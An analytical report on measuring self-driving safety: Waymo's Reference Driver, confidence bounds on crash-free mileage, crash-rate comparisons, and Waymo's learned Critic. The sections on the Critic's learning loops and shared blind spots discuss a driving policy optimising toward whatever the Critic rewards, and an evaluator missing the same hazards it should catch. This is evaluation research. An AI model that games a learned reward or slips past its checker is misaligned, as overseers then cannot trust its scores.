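Crashes alone are a poor measure of how well a car drives, because some are unavoidable and some bad driving causes no harm. To judge a car's response to danger, it helps to know what a good human driver would have done. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a model for this purpose, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, focused on when an attentive person would react. ReD also models whether the driver would brake or swerve, and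 how they would carry out the manoeuvre.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works. It uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to minimise surprise. At each moment the model does the following:

1. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast the image grows. Growth too slow for a person to notice is ignored.
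2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that follow traffic norms.
3. It works out how badly its current plan might end, and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best it finds.

In one run, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes. ReD takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise. Moving a foot to the brake pedal takes 0.2 seconds, so the car behind starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

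Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. In the first, the car ahead brakes suddenly. Over 896 runs, ReD, like people, took longer to react when the gap was larger and braked harder when the situation was more urgent.

In the second, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. The human data came from a driving simulator in Leeds, with 21 or 22 responses for each of three versions. In the version where the oncoming car headed straight at the driver, most people crashed, and ReD crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting ReD consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate to 51.6%, so it resembles people partly because its planning is limited. But in the version with the shallowest incursion, ReD typically began to steer at least half a second later than people did.

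The third conflict served as a test on new data, with no further adjustment to the model. In it, another car turned right into the driver's path at a junction. The human data came from a simulator in Canada, with 26 first responses for each of two versions. Schumann and colleagues report that the model closely reproduced the main effects in both simulator studies.

This is good evidence that ReD responds much like people do in these three conflicts. It is less clear whether ReD represents the "careful, competent" driver in Waymo's description, because Schumann and colleagues fitted it to volunteers' behavior, including their crashes. A model that usually crashes in one kind of conflict is also a low standard there for a car that has sensors on all sides and loses no time moving a foot between pedals.

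Waymo describes using ReD only to assess its driving system, but a developer could also use such a model to check a critic. ReD and the policy would face the same simulated conflicts, and the critic would score both drives. If ReD avoids a crash that the policy has, the critic should score ReD's drive higher. If both crash, the conflict may have been unavoidable, and a very low score for the policy might be unfair. Outside researchers could also run this test, since Waymo has released the model's research code under a non-commercial licence. The test would not cover everyday faults such as blocking a junction, for which nobody has validated ReD.

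### How much a crash-free record proves

Most of these measures are meant to predict crashes, so crashes are the strongest evidence about safety, but they are rare. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

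Short road trials can therefore prove little. In *World Engine*, Huawei's retrained system drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a safety driver taking over, while the original system needed one intervention. By the formula, the retrained system could still need an intervention as often as every 67 km. Even if the two systems were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that a single intervention happened with the original system.

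Even Waymo's much longer record is thin for some cities. Waymo's data through March 2026 show no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three of them. The rates in this table are crashes per million miles:

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Human rate | Waymo's highest plausible rate (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
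| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

The page lists a reduction of 100% for all three. Only the Los Angeles record is long enough to rule out a true rate equal to the human one. In Atlanta, Waymo's true rate could be more than twice the human rate, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of no such crash.

The formula gives a much tighter bound when human drivers would have had many crashes. Across all five cities, Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, while 45 would be expected at the human rate. Waymo's highest plausible rate is therefore 3/45 of the human rate, or at least 93% lower.

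Fatal crashes are the hardest case. Urtasun puts the human rate at roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show by this method that it was no worse than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so at that pace it would take about a year and a half. If the software changed during that time, the record would cover more than one release.

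### Waymo's crash comparison

For more common crashes, the fleet as a whole has enough miles for strong conclusions. It had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In Waymo's latest comparison, it had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes in which any airbag deployed were 82% less common.

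The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and counts its own crashes regardless of who caused them. It does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

The improvement also varies by crash type. Through March, airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 95% below the human rate (11 instead of 206), but front-to-rear airbag crashes were only 42% below it (28 instead of 48). A critic could judge intersections well and following distances badly, and the overall figure would still look excellent.

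The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but more in Austin. In Waymo's own data, its rates of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments in Austin are well below the human rates. Both results can be correct because they cover different kinds of crash and different years. Analysts also caution that the figures may not hold elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

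### Why a safe fleet does not validate its critic

Even if the crash comparison is accurate, it does not show that the critic judges driving well. Sensors, mapping, emergency braking, limits on where the cars operate and tests before each release can all prevent crashes too. Suppose a critic overlooks a fault that would cause 20 crashes a year, and other safeguards prevent 19 of them. The fleet has one extra crash a year, which nobody would notice among dozens of others. Waymo also uses its critic in training, which makes the critic's contribution even harder to isolate.

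A crash does not prove that the critic was wrong to give a good score either. If another driver runs into a Waymo car that has stopped properly at a red light, the critic should still give the Waymo car a good score.

Comparing driving software built with and without the critic would show whether the critic helps, but not whether its individual scores are right. Even an inaccurate critic can improve a policy, as DriveReward did.

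### Scoring first and counting crashes later

The direct test is to record the critic's scores before anyone knows what will happen, then see whether they predict incidents. Cao and colleagues neither demonstrate nor claim such a link for EPDMS. A fleet operator could test for one as follows:

1. Freeze the critic and have it score three months of driving.
2. Mark the junctions and stretches of road with the worst average scores, up to 5% of the fleet's mileage.
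3. Count the crashes in the next three months, in the marked places and elsewhere.
4. Check whether the scores predict crashes better than traffic volume and past crash records do.

The last step matters because busy junctions may have both low scores and many crashes, even if the critic has learned only to recognise busy junctions.

At its recent mileage and its rate of 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles, Waymo would have about 15 such crashes in three months. If the scores did not predict crashes, fewer than one of the 15 would be expected in the marked places, and the chance of four or more there would be about 0.5%. If the marked places were ten times as dangerous per mile as the rest, they would have about five of the crashes. Three months could therefore be enough to detect a strong predictor. If the marked places were only twice as dangerous, they would have one or two of the crashes,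 which could easily happen by chance. The same test would take years for crashes with serious injuries because they are so rare.

A critic can also look wrong because engineers fixed the behaviour that received low scores, which prevented the predicted crashes. Leaving a known danger in place to test the critic would be unacceptable. But when engineers have more low-scoring cases than they can fix at once, they could fix the urgent ones first and the rest in random order. They could then use the cases still waiting to estimate how often a low score is followed by an incident when nobody acts on it.

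## Waymo's critic and the question of independence

Waymo, which has the fleet to run such a test, has described its critic in two blog posts. The first, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, came out in December 2025. A spokesperson said the company wanted to show AI specialists how its technology differs from its competitors' (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, wrote the second, the list of ten lessons from August 2026, to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards he recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Both posts are therefore arguments for Waymo's approach as well as descriptions of it.

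Waymo calls the three main parts of its system the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The Driver is the policy, and the Critic is a learned critic in this report's sense.

### One model behind all three

All three parts start from the Waymo Foundation Model, a large model of how traffic looks and behaves. It has two encoders, networks that turn raw input into a form the rest of the model can use. One combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. The other is a vision-language model (VLM), trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates trajectories for the car.

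Waymo adapts this model into three kinds of *teacher*, one for each of the three jobs. The teachers are too large to run in a car, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud, so Waymo distills each one into a smaller *student*. The student Driver runs in the car. The student Critic finds interesting or problematic events in driving logs and gives feedback on driving quality.

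In a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said the fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving, which would take 5,000 people working full time to watch. The Critic reviews the driving first so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

The teacher Critic also builds evaluation datasets automatically. If Waymo tests the student on labels from its teacher, a high score shows only that the student copies the teacher well. DriveReward's legality labels have the same problem. Waymo does not explain in either post how the teacher learned what good driving is, or how many of its labels came from people.

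### The two learning loops

Waymo uses reinforcement learning in what it calls the inner loop. The Driver drives in the Simulator, and the Critic's judgements help determine the Driver's rewards and penalties. Dolgov said reinforcement learning needs "an opinion for the reward function", which the Critic supplies.

The outer loop starts from real driving:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Riders and local communities also report problems.
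2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and retrains the Driver on it.
3. The new Driver goes through the events in the Simulator, and the Critic verifies that the problem is gone.
4. Waymo's safety review decides whether the risk is acceptable, and only then does the new Driver go onto the road.

Waymo doesn't explain how it produces the better behaviour in the second step, but it can at least test alternatives in simulation. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes rerunning an event with different actions, for example to see whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

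The Critic thus helps find faults, train the Driver and check repairs. If it wrongly scores excessive waiting behind a parked van as caution, it will not flag the waiting in the logs, the reward will not discourage it, and a new Driver that waits just as long will pass the check. A rider's complaint could still start the loop, but the Critic might then pass a repair that changed nothing.

Even for faults the Critic recognises, a high score from the same Critic after training is weak evidence of better driving, because reinforcement learning pushes the Driver towards whatever the Critic scores highly. A separate version of the Critic, trained on different labels and never used in the reward, would give a stronger check. Waymo may well have one, but neither post mentions it.

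The standard the Critic uses to judge driving probably matters more now than it once did. Waymo used to train the Driver mainly on recordings of people driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed those recordings. Recordings of driverless miles show what the Driver did, without even a person's choice for comparison, so something else has to determine whether it drove well.

### What the verifiable signals could cover

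The Foundation Model passes learned features between its parts and also produces a structured description of the scene, with objects, their attributes, and a map of roads and lanes. Waymo says one benefit of this description is "strong verifiable feedback signals" for the Critic and for reinforcement learning, but it does not define "verifiable" or list the signals. "Verifiable" probably means that a program can recompute the signals from the description, as NAVSIM's rules do from labelled boxes and maps.

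Such a program could cover a good part of what Waymo wants the Critic to catch. Contact with another road user, speeding, crossing a line at a red light, and the forces in a turn or during braking are all simple to compute from positions, maps and signal states. A program could not easily tell whether the car understood a police officer's hand signals, or whether crossing a solid line to get round a burning vehicle was sensible. Dolgov called the structured description correct but "not sufficient". The Critic presumably relies on learned judgement in such cases, and Waymo doesn't disclose how it combines that judgement with programmed rules.

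The reliability of the signals also depends on whether the scene comes from simulation or a real drive. In Waymo's example of a simulated drive, the Simulator generates the camera and lidar data from the structured description, so the program has the exact position of each simulated pedestrian, even if the Driver fails to detect one. On the road, the description comes from perception, so the collision check cannot count a cyclist that perception misses.

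The omission can carry over into the outer loop. If Waymo rebuilds a road event from a description that leaves out the cyclist, the simulation will lack the cyclist too, and the retrained Driver passes a test that does not contain the hazard.

The structured description is also compact, which reduces the compute needed for large-scale simulation. In a talk excerpted in the forum post *Waymo's co-ceo presents on AI driving*, Dolgov said that Waymo can do some training and evaluation on the description alone and some on the full path from sensors to decisions. Runs on the description alone skip the sensors, so they can expose bad decisions but not hazards that perception would have missed.

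### Shared blind spots

Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate Critic reduces this risk only if it detects mistakes that the Driver misses. Because both come from the same Foundation Model, they may miss the same mistakes.

Suppose the Driver misses a hazard in one scene out of 1,000. If the Critic misses 10% of hazards, independently of the Driver, both miss the hazard in one scene out of 10,000. If the Critic has the same blind spots as the Driver, it catches none of the Driver's misses, and the figure stays at one in 1,000.

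The truth could lie anywhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of the Driver's misses that the Critic is bound to miss too, because both inherited the same weakness, and let m be the Critic's miss rate on the others. The share of scenes in which nobody notices the hazard is then

0.001 × (s + (1 − s) × m)

| Share of the Driver's misses due to a shared blind spot | Unnoticed hazards per million scenes, m = 10% | Unnoticed hazards per million scenes, m = 1% |
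|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 190 | 109 |
| 30% | 370 | 307 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Making the Critic ten times better removes 90% of the unnoticed hazards if no misses are shared, but only 17% if 30% of them are.

An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal this. If a million scenes contain one hazard each and the Driver misses 1,000 of them, a Critic that misses the same 1,000 would catch 99.9% of all hazards but none of the Driver's mistakes. The useful figure is the Critic's miss rate on hazards that the Driver missed, and measuring it requires another way to find those hazards.

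The Critic probably shares some of the Driver's errors. Dolgov said that the Critic needs a "similar fundamental understanding" to the Driver's, since the Driver also has to decide which of several possible futures to steer towards. If the Foundation Model's training data contains few examples of some kind of obstacle, both may inherit the weakness. Even language models from different developers share many errors when used as judges. But Waymo doesn't report in either post how much the Critic's and Driver's errors overlap, so the extent is unknown.

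Sharing a model also has advantages. A critic trained from scratch on less data might be independent and still miss half of the Driver's mistakes. That would leave 500 unnoticed hazards per million scenes, compared with 370 for a Critic that shares 30% of the Driver's blind spots and misses 10% of the rest. Many mistakes also happen after the Driver has perceived the scene correctly. If the Driver detects a cyclist but passes too close, a Critic with identical perception has the information it needs to penalize the pass.

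The Critic can also have more information than the Driver had. Dolgov described a case in San Francisco in which the Driver slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Lidar pulses had passed under the bus and picked up a faint trace of moving feet. If the Driver had missed that trace, a critic using data from only the same instant might have missed it too. A critic with the full log could use the later recording, in which the pedestrian walks out from behind the bus, and mark the Driver down for not slowing. Waymo doesn't state how much of the later recording its Critic uses, but hindsight could remove many blind spots. It would not help with an object that the sensors or the model never detect.

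### What else could catch a mistake

Besides the Critic, Waymo has a separate validation layer in the car that checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This reduces the harm from bad driving behavior that the Critic missed or even rewarded in training. It probably does less to prevent timid or awkward driving, since a car that waits too long breaks no physical limit.

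Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't say in its posts how independent it is. The August post describes it as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. According to the December post, the Foundation Model's decoder produces signals for trajectory validation, and the structured description is a basis for safety checks in the car. The layer may therefore make its own decision but share some inputs with the system it checks. If so, it would also miss any pedestrian that the shared perception missed, unless it has another source of information, and Waymo doesn't say whether it does.

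Other safeguards depend less on the Foundation Model. Before each deployment, Waymo combines several evaluation methods with expert human judgement, though it does not name the methods or explain what happens when their results disagree. The Reference Driver, whose standard comes from human reactions, may be one of these methods. Waymo (2026) quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Pena, calling human responses to conflict "a critical piece of the puzzle" in evaluating safety.

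Rider and community reports are useful for the same reason. Someone who complains that a car passed too close to a cyclist noticed the event without the model's help. These reports could provide the cases needed to measure shared blind spots, if each is matched with a record of whether the Critic flagged the problem. The sample would be biased, because people report what frightens or annoys them, and passengers looking at their phones miss most of what happens on the road.

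Crashes happen whether or not any model notices the danger, so Waymo's low reported crash rate is good evidence that the whole system rarely fails badly. A blind spot shared by the Driver, the Critic and the validation layer would eventually show up in the crash record, but only after someone had been hit.

### Figures missing from the two posts

Waymo writes that the Critic, together with calibrated driving data, can "precisely measure the Driver's quality in any scenario". It gives no figure for that precision. Neither post includes

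- how often the Critic misses bad driving or flags good driving
- how often it agrees with people, and how often those people agree with one another
- how much of the reward comes from the Critic, and how much from formulas
- how often the Critic approves a repair that human reviewers or later driving show to be inadequate
- how often the Driver and the Critic miss the same hazard.

The error rates of published critics are a poor guide to these numbers. DriveReward, for example, is a small model that uses a single front camera, while Waymo's Critic comes from a much richer model and may be far more accurate. Waymo's researchers have also published the Rater Feedback Score and an experiment with Gemini as a judge, with results for both, but neither blog post connects them to the Critic.

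Some other developers have released more detail about particular evaluators, mostly in research papers. NVIDIA did so for DriveJudge, and Xiaomi did so for the reward in DriveZero. These details don't establish the quality of any critic either company uses in its commercial cars.

Waabi's published realism score measures its simulator, not a critic. Waymo cited internal benchmarks for the realism of its own simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026).
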